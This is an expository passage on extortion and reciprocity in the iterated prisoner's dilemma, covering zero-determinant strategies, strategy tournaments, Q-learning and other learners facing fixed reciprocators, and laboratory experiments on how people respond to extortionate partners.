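How players change strategy also matters. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations*, placed five strategies on networks where players interact only with their neighbours. When players imitated a neighbour, extortion and unconditional cooperation disappeared at every payoff setting. When players updated myopically, switching to a strategy that would earn more against their present neighbours, all five strategies could coexist if the temptation to defect was large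 enough or some players had many more neighbours than others. An extortioner's neighbour earns more by cooperating, but a player who copies only successful neighbours may never discover this.

Extortion can also last if extortioners never play each other. Hilbe and colleagues modelled two populations, such as a host species and its microbes, in which hosts play only against microbes. If both evolved at a similar speed, neither could extort the other. If the microbes evolved faster, the hosts came to extort them and, in one example, took more than 90% of the surplus. The slower side has the advantage because a fast-evolving side would start always defecting against the cooperators it had produced, and so would lose them.

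### Larger tournaments

Entrants in a tournament don't copy each other. Each plays every other, so its score is what it would earn in a population where all the entries are equally common. The score therefore measures how fast a strategy would start to spread in that population, but it is less useful for predicting what happens later.

In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Harper, Knight and colleagues ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times, with 200 rounds per match. They had trained some of the strategies themselves against more than 170 opponents. They trained most of these with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varied a set of candidates and kept those with the highest average scores. The candidates included lookup tables, small neural networks and machines that switch between a few internal states.

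Trained strategies took the first eleven places, and tit-for-tat never won the tournament. The best strategy, a lookup table based on the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two, averaged 2.96 per round but outscored its opponent in only about 48 of 175 matches. A constant defector won about 162 matches and an extortioner with χ = 4 won about 151, but none of the 15 strategies that won the most matches was among the 15 with the highest scores.

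The trained memory-one strategy finished tenth with the vector (1, 0.52, 0, 0.12). Like the generous ZD strategy (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4), it is a partner strategy and never defects first. It forgives a defection against its own cooperation about half the time, more often than the generous ZD strategy. But after defecting against a cooperator, it always defects again, so it profits from anyone who doesn't retaliate. Training for a high score therefore produced forgiveness but not generosity in the ZD sense. It didn't produce extortion either, which Harper and colleagues suggest may be because several of the training opponents retaliate harshly.

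When moves went wrong 5% of the time, the best scores fell to about 2.57. DBS, a hand-written program designed to distinguish accidental defections from deliberate ones, came first in at least three quarters of the tournaments. Two strategies trained with errors usually came next. DBS's success depended on the error rate, since with its default settings it did not win when the rate was 1%.

*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* reports 25,000 reruns of the tournament. Tit-for-tat won 63% of them and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so Axelrod's single run could well have had another winner. Borufsen's program mostly plays tit-for-tat, but it can break out of alternating retaliation, and every 25 moves it checks whether its opponent looks random or mostly hostile.

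An error rate of 1% reduced the average cooperation rate among Axelrod's entrants from 75% to 65%, and Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat. In a larger field of 272 that combined Axelrod's entrants with a modern library, trained strategies again did best, and Borufsen's program was the highest-placed original, at 16th. When errors were added to this larger field, the highest-placed original came fifth at a 1% error rate and third at 5%. Some of the more complex originals had safeguards that were of little use in Axelrod's cooperative, error-free tournament.

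### Do the top performers extort?

A strategy that uses a long history doesn't have a vector of four probabilities, but we can still ask whether it behaves like an extortioner in a given match. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, developed a test for this:

1. Count how often the player cooperated after CC, CD, DC and DD.
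2. Treat these frequencies as a memory-one strategy and subtract 1 from the first two, as in the construction of ZD strategies.
3. Find the nearest set of numbers that satisfies the equation for a line through mutual defection. This gives an estimate of χ and an error, the sum of the squared differences.
4. Suspect extortion if the error is small and the estimated χ is above 1.

In one of their examples, an extortioner with χ = 2 and the vector (8/9, 1/2, 1/3, 0) plays 20 rounds against an opponent who alternates between C and D. Its observed frequencies are 2/2, 1/5, 3/8 and 0/4. These look quite different from its true probabilities, but the nearest fit is (0.85, 0.30, 0.475, 0), with an error of 0.04 and an estimated χ of 1.94.

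Both conditions in the last step are necessary. A constant defector has an error of only 0.06, but its estimated χ is negative. The method also has difficulty when both players cooperate throughout a match, because they never show what they would do after a defection. Knight and colleagues fill such gaps with the player's overall cooperation rate, which makes a tit-for-tat player look exactly like an unconditional cooperator, with an error of 1.24.

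They applied the test to a tournament of 204 strategies:

| Rank by score | Strategy | Score per round | Matches won | Rounds of mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trained lookup table | 2.94 | 23% | 9% |
| 31 | Generous ZD, χ = 2 | 2.72 | 0% | 8% |
| 69 | Tit-for-tat | 2.64 | 0% | 16% |
| 88 | Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.62 | 10% | 12% |
| 200 | Extortionate, χ = 2 | 1.82 | 85% | 65% |
| 203 | Always defect | 1.81 | 93% | 80% |

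The extortioner behaved nearly the same way against every opponent and spent about two thirds of its rounds in mutual defection. The top performers did not extort each other, but they came closer to extortion against low-ranking opponents. Knight and colleagues conclude that selective extortion can work, but extorting everyone is self-defeating.

The second half of this conclusion has stronger support than the first. Against the weakest entrants, the top performers' errors were low and mutual defection was common. A player who had given up on a hostile opponent would produce the same pattern, as the constant defector's low error shows. To establish extortion, we would need to see the opponent cooperating and getting the smaller share of the surplus.

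### Does the entry list decide the winner?

A strategy's tournament score is its average against the strategies that entered, so a different field could produce a different winner. With the standard payoffs, for example, an extortioner with χ = 3 earns 3.73 against an unconditional cooperator, while a generous ZD player earns 3. The extortioner outscores the generous strategy if unconditional cooperators make up more than about 52% of the field and the rest are generous ZD players.

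The actual tournaments bear the objection out as far as the top places are concerned:

| Field | Winner | Generous ZD, χ = 2 | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's 63 entries | Tit-for-tat in 63% of reruns | Not entered | Usually 1st |
| The same, with the entries from Stewart and Plotkin's 2012 tournament | Generous ZD | 1st | 4th |
| 204 strategies | Trained lookup table | 31st | 69th |
| 272 strategies | Trained lookup table | Below 16th | Below 16th |

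In the second field, GTFT with q = 1/3 came third, and only 0.022 points per round separated the first four. The reproduction study also added every possible group of one to four new strategies to Axelrod's list, running nearly 79 million tournaments. Tit-for-tat still won between 61% and 85% of them, depending on group size. This doesn't prove its strength, because four newcomers among 67 entrants hardly change the average opponent. The study concludes that tit-for-tat is hard to beat as long as most entrants are Axelrod's, many of which were designed to cooperate with it.

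The same caution applies to the trained strategies' lead, because Harper and colleagues tested them largely against the opponents used to train them, and say that the best settings depend on the pool of opponents. DBS, which beat the trained strategies at a 5% error rate, was not in the version of the library used for most of the training.

Knight and colleagues gave each of their strategies an equal share of a population and applied the replicator equation, so that strategies that scored badly became rarer. Only 39 strategies ended with more than 1% of the population. All of them were high scorers, and the two most common had also taken the top two places in the tournament. Once the weak strategies have become rare, the number originally entered no longer affects the result, but the possible winners are still limited to the strategies that were entered.

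Extortioners' poor scores depend less on which strategies are entered. They won many matches but scored badly in Stewart and Plotkin's small tournament and in larger ones with 176 and 204 strategies. In any tournament, an extortioner profits only from opponents that keep cooperating while getting the smaller share, and it earns about P against defectors, tit-for-tat players and other extortioners.

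Copying would also break up the made-up field that favoured extortion. If only extortioners and unconditional cooperators remain, they can coexist when 44% are extortioners, and everyone then averages about 2.52. A constant defector who joins them earns more, 3.22, because it earns 5 against each cooperator in every round. As defectors spread, they displace the cooperators that extortioners depend on.

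## Does a learner facing a fixed reciprocator come to cooperate?

A naive learner whose partner never changes strategy learns to cooperate when cooperation yields a higher long-run payoff and the learner can infer this from the payoffs it receives. A generous partner makes both conditions harder to meet.

### What forgiveness leaves to learn

Let X play GTFT in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and let Y be a learner who cooperates in a share x of the rounds. X then cooperates in x + q(1 − x) of the rounds, so Y's payoff per round is

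s_Y = 3[x + q(1 − x)] − x = 3q + (2 − 3q)x.

Y's payoff from full cooperation is 2, however generous X is. Forgiveness only raises Y's payoff from defecting, so the more X forgives, the less Y gains by switching from defection to cooperation.

| Generosity q | Y's payoff at cooperation rate x | Gain from always cooperating instead of always defecting | Rounds of defection needed to notice the gain |
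|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit-for-tat) | 2x | 2 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1 + x | 1 | 8 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 + 0.5x | 0.5 | 36 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 + 0.2x | 0.2 | 216 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 0 | no number is enough |

While Y keeps defecting, its average payoff fluctuates because X forgives at random. The last column gives the number of rounds after which the expected difference between this average and the 2 per round from steady cooperation is twice the standard error of the average.

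Cooperation is still Y's best choice at q = 0.6, but Y needs 27 times as many rounds to detect this as at q = 1/3. A GTFT player that expects to meet learners should therefore keep q well below the safe limit of 2/3, even if it never meets a committed defector.

With the standard payoffs, Y's incentive to cooperate also depends on how much it already cooperates. Suppose Y cooperates with probability x in every round, regardless of earlier moves. At q = 1/3, Y's payoff is (7 + 4x − 2x²)/3, and the gain from a little more cooperation shrinks to zero as x approaches 1. At q = 0.4, Y's payoff peaks at x = 5/6, where Y earns 3.02 and X earns 2.68. A learner that adjusts only its overall rate of cooperation would settle there, defecting in one round out of six on average and mildly exploiting X.

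### Climbing one's own payoff

Press and Dyson's "evolutionary" player makes small changes to all four of its probabilities and keeps those that raise its long-run payoff. Press and Dyson conjectured that, against an extortioner, some path of such changes always leads to the highest scores available to both players. As evidence, they gave numerical examples with the standard payoffs in which the evolutionary player started from constant defection.

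We can work out the first step of such a path when X uses the extortionate strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), which has χ = 3, and both players are defecting. Y can change its payoff only by sometimes cooperating after mutual defection. Each time Y does so, it gets 0 instead of 1. X then cooperates in the next round with probability 7/26, and while Y defects, each cooperative move by X is followed by another with probability 1/2. Once X starts cooperating, Y therefore gets 5 instead of 1 for two rounds on average, a gain of 8 points. Y loses 1 point by cooperating and gains an expected 8 × 7/26 ≈ 2.15 in return, for a net gain of 1.15. X gains 3.46, three times as much.

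The existence of one good path would not be enough for X to rely on, since Y might take another and get stuck on a lower peak. Chen and Zinger (2014), in *The Robustness of Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, proved that this cannot happen. Their theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The payoffs satisfy S < P < R < T and 2P < S + T < 2R.
- X keeps to one ZD strategy with χ of at least 1, so that the two payoffs rise together. Extortionate strategies, generous ones and tit-for-tat all qualify.
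- Y uses a memory-one strategy and changes it smoothly, and its long-run payoff rises throughout.
- Y does not stop while a further change could still raise its payoff, and it does not slow down so much that it never arrives.

Every path of this kind reaches the highest payoffs on X's line in finite time. If X sometimes defects after mutual cooperation, Y ends up always cooperating after rounds in which it cooperated, whatever X did. If X never defects then, Y only has to end up always cooperating after mutual cooperation.

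Y need not become an unconditional cooperator, because the theorem does not determine what Y would do after outcomes that no longer occur. For example, Y can end up playing tit-for-tat against the generous strategy (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4). Both players then cooperate in every round, so Y never retaliates, but it would if X later tried to take advantage of it. Against an extortioner, Y has to learn to tolerate X's defections.

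In their proof, Chen and Zinger examine how Y's payoff changes when Y raises one of its four probabilities of cooperating. Whether the payoff rises or falls depends on the product of two factors, each linear in each of the other three probabilities. Each factor therefore takes its extreme values when those three probabilities are all 0 or 1, so Chen and Zinger could check just those eight combinations. They found that cooperating more after any outcome never lowers Y's payoff against these strategies, apart from some special cases with more than one stationary distribution, which they handled separately.

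GTFT with q below 2/3 is a ZD strategy of this type in the donation game, so every such learner ends up in mutual cooperation with it, at 2 points each. But the theorem also applies to extortioners. With the standard payoffs and χ = 3, the learner ends up with 1.91 and the extortioner with 3.73. A learner that simply makes whatever changes raise its own payoff has no defence against extortion, unlike one that holds out for a better share.

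Outside the ZD family, greater willingness to cooperate does not always raise payoffs. In one of Chen and Zinger's examples, two players take turns defecting until Y defects twice in a row, after which both cooperate for a while. Both would earn more if Y were less willing to cooperate after a round in which X cooperated and Y defected.

*Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) compared how a selfish learner adapts to different fixed partners in a donation game with b = 5 and c = 2. Against most strategies picked without regard to incentives, the learner came to defect all the time and left its partner with a low payoff. Against win-stay, lose-shift, it eventually cooperated, but learning could be slow, and the partner's payoff could fall along the way. Against tit-for-tat, it learned to cooperate quickly, and both payoffs rose throughout.

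### When the line itself can change

Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, let the ZD players themselves adapt in small steps. Everyone in their population enforces the same line, described by its slope and by κ, the payoff a player gets against a copy of itself. They used adaptive dynamics, in which the population moves in the direction that would most benefit a slightly different newcomer.

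Suppose a newcomer uses the same χ as everyone else but a κ that is higher by a small amount δ. Solving the two players' equations gives the newcomer κ + δ/(1 + χ) and the resident it plays κ + χδ/(1 + χ). With χ = 3, the newcomer gains a quarter of δ and the resident gains three quarters. In a large population, residents mostly play each other and earn κ, so the newcomer does better than they do and κ keeps rising until it reaches R. The slope never changes, because players with the same κ earn κ against each other whatever their slopes. A large population of extortioners with χ = 3 therefore becomes one of generous players with χ = 3. If the line slopes down instead, κ falls and the population moves towards constant defection.

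In a population of N players, the newcomer also competes with the partners it helps, so κ rises only if χ is less than N − 1, the same condition that a lone generous player faced among extortioners. With two players, κ always falls. A player who copies whoever earns more would therefore copy a lone extortioner, whereas one who adjusts its strategy to raise its own payoff learns to cooperate with the extortioner.

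### Q-learning against tit-for-tat

So far the learner has known which changes would raise its long-run payoff. A reinforcement learner has to estimate this from the payoffs it receives. Q-learning, a widely used method, keeps a table with one value, Q, for each move in each state, where the state is whatever the learner remembers about earlier play. The value estimates the total future payoff from making that move and then playing as well as possible. As Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) explain in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, the learner updates the value after each round:

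new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (payoff + γ × highest Q in the next state).

The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and the discount factor γ sets how much the learner values future payoffs. An ε-greedy learner makes a random move with probability ε and otherwise picks the move with the higher Q-value.

Against tit-for-tat, the learner needs to remember only its own last move, because this determines what the partner does next. In the donation game with γ = 0.9, the correct values are:

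| Learner's last move | Q of cooperating | Q of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| C | 20.0 | 18.3 |
| D | 17.0 | 15.3 |

In both states, cooperating lowers the learner's payoff by 1 now and raises it by 3 in the next round. The learner values that later gain at 2.7, so cooperating is worth 1.7 more than defecting.

A learner that starts with every Q at zero takes a while to learn to cooperate. Suppose that α = 0.1 and that the learner breaks ties by defecting, so it defects in the first round. It gets 3, the tit-for-tat player retaliates, and the learner goes on defecting for 0 per round. Whenever it cooperates at random, it loses 1, but the tit-for-tat player cooperates in the next round and the learner gets 3 by defecting again. After eight such experiments, cooperating after its own defection has a higher Q than defecting again, so the learner starts to alternate between cooperating and defecting,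 which averages 1 per round. To discover that steady cooperation earns 2 per round, it must also try cooperating twice in a row, which for a long time seems worse than defecting after it has cooperated.

With ε = 0.1, the learner takes about 160 rounds to reach the alternating stage and typically more than a thousand more to move beyond it. In a 200-round match like those in Axelrod's first tournament, it would not reach steady cooperation.

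Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated Q-learners that differed in how much history they used, whether they stored values in a table or a recurrent neural network, and how their exploration changed over time. All of them learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat. They had more trouble against another Q-learner, because that opponent kept changing and had no built-in policy of encouraging cooperation. Longer histories, tables and longer periods of exploration worked best.

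A learner can also come to cooperate when only some of its partners are reciprocators. In *Catalytic evolution of cooperation in a population with behavioural bimodality* (2024), Q-learners, each with four neighbours, shared a population with tit-for-tat players. Q-learners with no tit-for-tat neighbour preferred to defect in every state. Those with one began to choose cooperation, and those with two or more preferred it in every state.

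### Patience, memory and experiments

Whether a Q-learner should cooperate depends on its **discount factor**. Because the return on cooperating comes a round later, the earlier condition for the donation game, b(p − q) > c, becomes, against a GTFT player,

3γ(1 − q) > 1.

To cooperate, the learner needs a discount factor γ above 1/3 against tit-for-tat, above 1/2 against GTFT with q = 1/3, and above 0.83 with q = 0.6. At q = 2/3, no γ below 1 is enough. The learner must therefore be more patient, as well as more observant, when the reciprocator is more generous.

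An extortioner can also make learning harder without meaning to. The scale factor φ does not affect the line, but when φ is small, X rarely switches between cooperation and defection, so it takes longer to reward Y for cooperating. The long-run averages are the same, but a learner that discounts the future responds differently. The table shows this for the standard payoffs:

| Scale factor φ | X's strategy | γ above which constant defection is no longer Y's best reply | γ above which constant cooperation is Y's best reply |
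|---|---|---|---|
| 1/13 | (0.69, 0, 0.54, 0) | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| 1/26 | (0.85, 0.5, 0.27, 0) | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| 1/260 | (0.98, 0.95, 0.03, 0) | 0.95 | 0.99 |

A learner with γ = 0.9 would fully cooperate with an extortioner who uses either of the larger scale factors, but it would always defect against one who uses φ = 1/260. Chen and Zinger's theorem applies equally to all three scale factors because their learner considers only long-run average payoffs.

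*Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) gives the corresponding thresholds for two other partners. Against win-stay, lose-shift, the best reply is to play the same strategy if γ exceeds (T − R)/(R − P), and to always defect if γ is lower. Against Grim, which never forgives, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P). The two thresholds are 1/2 and 1/3 in the donation game. With the standard payoffs they are 1 and 1/2, so a learner that discounts the future at all does best by always defecting against win-stay, lose-shift.

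Memory determines whether the learner can connect a retaliation with the defection that caused it. If a learner has no memory and cooperates at a fixed rate, its move in each round is independent of the tit-for-tat player's move. In the donation game, defecting therefore seems to yield a payoff exactly 1 higher on average. Because the learner has only one state, it expects the same discounted future after either move, so more patience doesn't correct the mistake. Zheng and colleagues point out that a learner who sees only its own last move often knows too little about its surroundings. That move is enough information against a single reactive partner, but the replies of an extortioner or a win-stay, lose-shift player depend on both players' last moves.

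Exploration can teach a learner the value of cooperation, but it can also destroy cooperation. One experimental defection ends cooperation with a Grim player for good. With ε = 0.1, the learner defects at random in 5% of rounds, so cooperation with Grim would last only about 20 rounds. With a tit-for-tat or GTFT player, the learner can restore cooperation. The 2021 study also found that a Q-learner facing win-stay, lose-shift rarely cooperates after its opponent defects while it is learning, so its estimate of that move's value improves slowly.

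With a higher learning rate, each experiment changes the learner's estimates more. In the tit-for-tat example, raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 means the learner needs one experiment instead of eight to start alternating. It would then need about four more, instead of roughly 25, to reach steady cooperation.

Against a GTFT player, a high learning rate also makes the learner overreact to chance. At q = 1/3 and γ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 0.8 more than defection. After the learner defects, its next payoff depends on whether the GTFT player forgives it. At α = 0.5, this randomness alone gives each Q-value a standard deviation of about 0.82, as large as the difference the learner has to detect. At α = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 0.32. A fast learner is therefore better suited to a strict reciprocator, because learning against a forgiving one requires averaging over more experience.

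All of these settings also affect what happens when both players learn, although the partner's strategy then changes too. For example, *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that two Q-learners can learn win-stay, lose-shift if their starting values are optimistic enough.

### Learners that take the other player's moves as given

Some learning algorithms guarantee "no regret", which means that over a long game, any shortfall between the learner's average payoff and what it would have earned by playing the best single move every round shrinks to zero. The standard version of this comparison assumes that the other player, X, would have made the same moves whatever the learner, Y, had done.

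This assumption is wrong against a reciprocator. In the donation game, each time Y cooperated, it would have earned 1 more if it had defected and X's move had stayed the same. Y's total regret for not having always defected therefore equals the number of rounds in which it cooperated. Its average regret can approach zero only if the share of rounds in which it cooperates also approaches zero.

The argument applies to every strategy X might use, including tit-for-tat, GTFT and extortion. With tit-for-tat, both players end up earning 0 per round instead of the 2 they would get from mutual cooperation. With GTFT at q = 1/3, the learner exploits X, earning 1 per round while X loses 1/3, although it would have earned 2 by cooperating. An extortioner gets no surplus from such a learner.

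A stricter standard, policy regret, compares Y's payoff with what Y would have earned from a different course of play, given how X would have responded to it. Always cooperating with a tit-for-tat player would have earned 2 per round, so a learner that defects has high policy regret. A learner can therefore satisfy the usual regret guarantee without having learned that X reciprocates.

### Reciprocity in richer games

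In most real interactions, no single move is labelled "defect", so a player cannot just copy the other's last move. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, proposed approximate Markov tit-for-tat, a version of tit-for-tat for such settings. The agent has access to the game before it meets its partner. It learns how to cooperate and how to defect through deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to represent values or policies.

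During play, the agent estimates how much its partner gains by departing from the cooperative policy, using either a learned Q function or simulations of how play would continue. When the partner has gained too much, the agent defects for long enough to cancel the gain and then returns to cooperation. Because retaliation depends on the partner's gain, the agent does not need a list of forbidden moves. If its estimates are wrong, however, it may punish a harmless action or overlook a harmful one.

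Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent computes its strategy in advance. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, instead trained agents to reciprocate while playing alongside selfish learners. These agents improved outcomes for the group in a two-player game and in five-player social dilemmas. Because all the players learn at the same time, this is a harder test than one with a fixed partner, but it is also harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the incentives that reciprocity created.

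McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues addressed the incentives directly by extending ZD strategies to stochastic games, in which the situation can change from round to round. Their "enforcer" learns a strategy that keeps the two players' payoffs in a chosen relation, instead of trying to raise its own payoff.

In the donation game, copying Y's last move is enough to keep the payoffs equal. In a more complicated game, the enforcer has to learn how much each of its moves contributes to the departure from the relation it enforces. It uses one neural network to estimate these contributions and another to choose moves. After each round, it adjusts both networks to reduce the part of the departure that its next move would leave uncorrected on average.

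McAvoy and colleagues trained an enforcer to make both players' payoffs equal, using 100 random memory-one opponents in turn, none of which was learning. Games averaged 100 rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs, the enforcer started with an easily exploited strategy and ended close to tit-for-tat. The method also worked in a game where one player is red, the other is blue, and red and blue coins appear alternately. A player gains 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2.

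In another test, players could defect, cooperate mildly or cooperate fully. Mild cooperation lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, while full cooperation lowers it by 2.5 and raises the other's by 4. Each player therefore gets 2 if both cooperate mildly, but only 1.5 if both cooperate fully. The enforcer kept the two players' payoffs roughly equal, so mild cooperation gave its opponent the highest payoff.

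A second enforcer in this game aimed for the generous relation 2 − s_X = 2(2 − s_Y), which no strategy can enforce there. The strategy it learned left the opponent an area of possible payoffs instead of a line, but the opponent's best reply still led to mutual mild cooperation. So exact enforcement is unnecessary if the learner will reach its best reply, but it matters more if learning may stop early, because a line of equal payoffs protects X at every stage.

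McAvoy and colleagues also paired an enforcer with a learner that used policy gradient, a method that uses experience to estimate which changes in the learner's move probabilities will raise its payoff, then makes them. Each round of the prisoner's dilemma was followed by several rounds in which neither player earned anything. Averaged over 100 runs, both players' payoffs rose slowly. Some pairs soon reached mutual cooperation, while others made little progress.

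In the unsuccessful run that McAvoy and colleagues examined, the enforcer had aligned the incentives by the hundredth game, so that whatever raised the learner's payoff also raised the enforcer's, but the learner had not reached the better outcome. They attribute the failure to the learner's use of policy gradient and expect a more sophisticated learner to do better. An enforcer that cannot choose its partner loses the same payoff whether the incentives or the learning method caused the failure.

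## Does refusing to be extorted pay?

An extortioner's gains depend on the other player's cooperation. With the standard payoffs and χ = 3, a partner who always defects instead of always cooperating loses 0.91 per round, while the extortioner loses 2.73. Partial refusal reduces both payoffs in the same ratio.

A naive learner considers only its own loss and gives in. Press and Dyson noted that a player who understands the extortioner can instead refuse, hoping the extortioner will lower χ. They compared this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In a repeated game, a player can later recover what it lost by refusing, but only if the extortioner responds to the refusal.

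### People against an extortionate program

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 biology students play 60 rounds each against a computer program. They did not tell the students how long the game would last or that their partner was a program. Each point of the standard payoffs was worth ten cents, and the program used one of four ZD strategies:

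| Program | Strategy | Subjects | Program's payoff if the subject always cooperates | Program's actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate, χ = 3 | (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0) | 16 | 3.73 | 1.92 |
| Mildly extortionate, χ = 1.5 | (6/7, 0, 11/14, 0) | 14 | 3.31 | 2.08 |
| Mildly generous, χ = 1.5 | (1, 1/13, 1, 2/13) | 14 | 3.00 | 2.35 |
| Strongly generous, χ = 3 | (1, 2/11, 1, 4/11) | 16 | 3.00 | 2.37 |

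The extortionate programs outscored every subject they met, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. Subjects cooperated in 34% of rounds with extortionate programs and 68% with generous ones. Between the first ten rounds and the last ten, cooperation with generous programs rose from 53% to 76%. Cooperation with extortionate programs rose only from 30% to 40%, which could be chance. By the last ten rounds, a third of the subjects facing an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing a generous program.

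When a subject's cooperation rate was ten percentage points lower, the strong extortioner earned about 0.29 less per round and the subject 0.11 less. The subjects got nothing in return for this loss because the program never changed its strategy. Those who met the strong extortioner earned €7.65 on average, excluding the €10 show-up fee, while full cooperation would have earned them about €11.

Perhaps 60 rounds were too few for subjects to discover that cooperating with an extortioner raises their own payoff. Hilbe and colleagues reply that the generous programs were just as complicated and gave similar incentives, yet subjects did learn to cooperate with them. The incentive was slightly larger with the strong extortioner. A subject who switches from constant defection to constant cooperation gains 0.91 per round with it, compared with 0.77 with the strongly generous program.

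The researchers explain this mainly by fairness. Subjects earn the most by cooperating fully with either kind of program, but doing so splits the payoffs equally with a generous program and as unequally as possible with an extortioner. More than half of the subjects later said that a concern for equality had influenced them. But a habit of reciprocating would have much the same effect. Subjects cooperated 81% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22% of the time after it had defected. A strict tit-for-tat player never compares payoffs, yet would always cooperate with a generous program, which opens with cooperation, and would end up in permanent defection with an extortioner.

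McAvoy and colleagues used the same data to test whether selfish learning could explain the result. They simulated two learners. One was selfish, and the other tried to raise the players' total payoff when their payoffs were close and to reduce the difference when they were far apart. The selfish learner came to cooperate fully with extortioners, but the second learner, like the subjects, did not. In the two strong treatments, subjects started at 31% cooperation and ended at 85% with the generous program but only 33% with the extortionate one.

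This is evidence against the model's selfish learner, which knows exactly what each change of strategy would earn. A selfish person who had to estimate those earnings from 60 rounds of partly random play might also have failed to learn. The test compared only two learning rules, so it does not distinguish fairness from habitual reciprocity.

### Longer games and known machines

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, tested whether extortion had failed because players had too little time or because they didn't know their partner was a machine. They used the two strong programs and the same payoffs in points. Half of their 256 students played 60 rounds and half played at least 500. The experimenters told half of each group that they faced a fixed computer program and the rest only that they faced a fixed opponent. Each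 of the eight combinations of program, game length and information had 32 students.

| What subjects knew | 60 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Fixed opponent" | Generosity earned more | Generosity earned more |
| "Fixed computer program" | No significant difference | Extortion earned more, 2.94 to 2.26 |

Extortion did better only when subjects both played the longer game and had the information about the program. Those subjects cooperated at similar rates with both programs, in 68% of rounds with the extortioner and 65% with the generous one. Cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred. Half of the extortionate programs averaged more than the 3 points that mutual cooperation yields, which a generous program cannot do. The payoff relations that the programs enforce imply that subjects scored about 1.65 points per round with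 the extortioner and 2.75 with the generous program.

Subjects who played 500 rounds without knowing about the program cooperated less and less with the extortioner, so the 2014 result was not simply due to stopping too early. When subjects knew they faced a computer, they still cooperated less with the extortioner than with the generous program in the 60-round game, but this difference disappeared in the 500-round game. McAvoy and colleagues' statement that the difference disappears when people know they face a computer is therefore true only of the long game.

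The experiment does not show why the information mattered. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine. But a subject who knows that the partner is a fixed program also knows that refusing will not change its behaviour, which is another possible explanation. To separate the two, experimenters would need to tell some subjects that they faced a person who could not change strategy. Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would treat such a person like a computer.

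### People who extort people

A human extortioner can give way, so refusal might work better against people. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, paired 102 students with each other for 49 rounds, again at ten cents a point, without telling them how many rounds they would play. Some pairs could also win a €10 bonus for outearning the partner by at least 10%:

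| Who could win the bonus | Pairs | Cooperation | Rounds of mutual defection | Points per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15 | 55% | 24% | 2.31 |
| One player, chosen at random | 18 | 35% | 46% | 1.89 |
| Whichever player outearned the other | 18 | 35% | 45% | 1.90 |

The bonus was worth about as much as a player in these pairs earned from the whole game. In 18 pairs only one player could win it, and ten of those players did. Partners often responded to extortion by defecting, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative. When only one player could win the bonus, extortioners were less likely to return cooperation in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30, and when either player could win it, they were no more likely to.

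The bonus raised these players' earnings from below those of the generous players in the pairs without a bonus to well above them. Occasional refusal by a partner reduced the extortioner's points but did not put the bonus at risk, because the bonus depended on the ratio between the two players' earnings. A partner could have prevented the extortioner from winning it by always defecting, but would then have earned little.

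Becks and Milinski assigned the bonus at random, so their experiment is good evidence that the bonus made people compete harder and cooperate less. The evidence that participants used extortionate strategies is weaker. The researchers identified likely extortioners partly by whether they had outearned their partners, then examined how the two payoffs were related. They acknowledge that the behaviour was not strict extortion in Press and Dyson's sense.

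An extortioner can also withstand refusal by finding another partner. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) reports an experiment with 167 students in which one central player in each group played separate prisoner's dilemmas with two others for 60 rounds. In 29 of the 46 groups, the central player could replace one partner every ten rounds with a fourth player who was sitting out and earning nothing.

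The researchers counted a central player as an extortioner if the player cooperated at least 10% less than their partners and the partners who cooperated more also earned more. Thirteen of the 29 central players who could replace partners met both conditions, compared with one of the 17 who could not. These 13 averaged 2.71 points per interaction and their partners averaged 1.61, while the other 16 who could replace partners averaged 2.21.

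Refusing was expensive here because it could end the game for the player who refused. The least cooperative partners of extortioners earned €4.59 in total, compared with €7.53 for the least cooperative partners of other central players. Still, more than half of the players who could end a partner's game did not use that power to extort.

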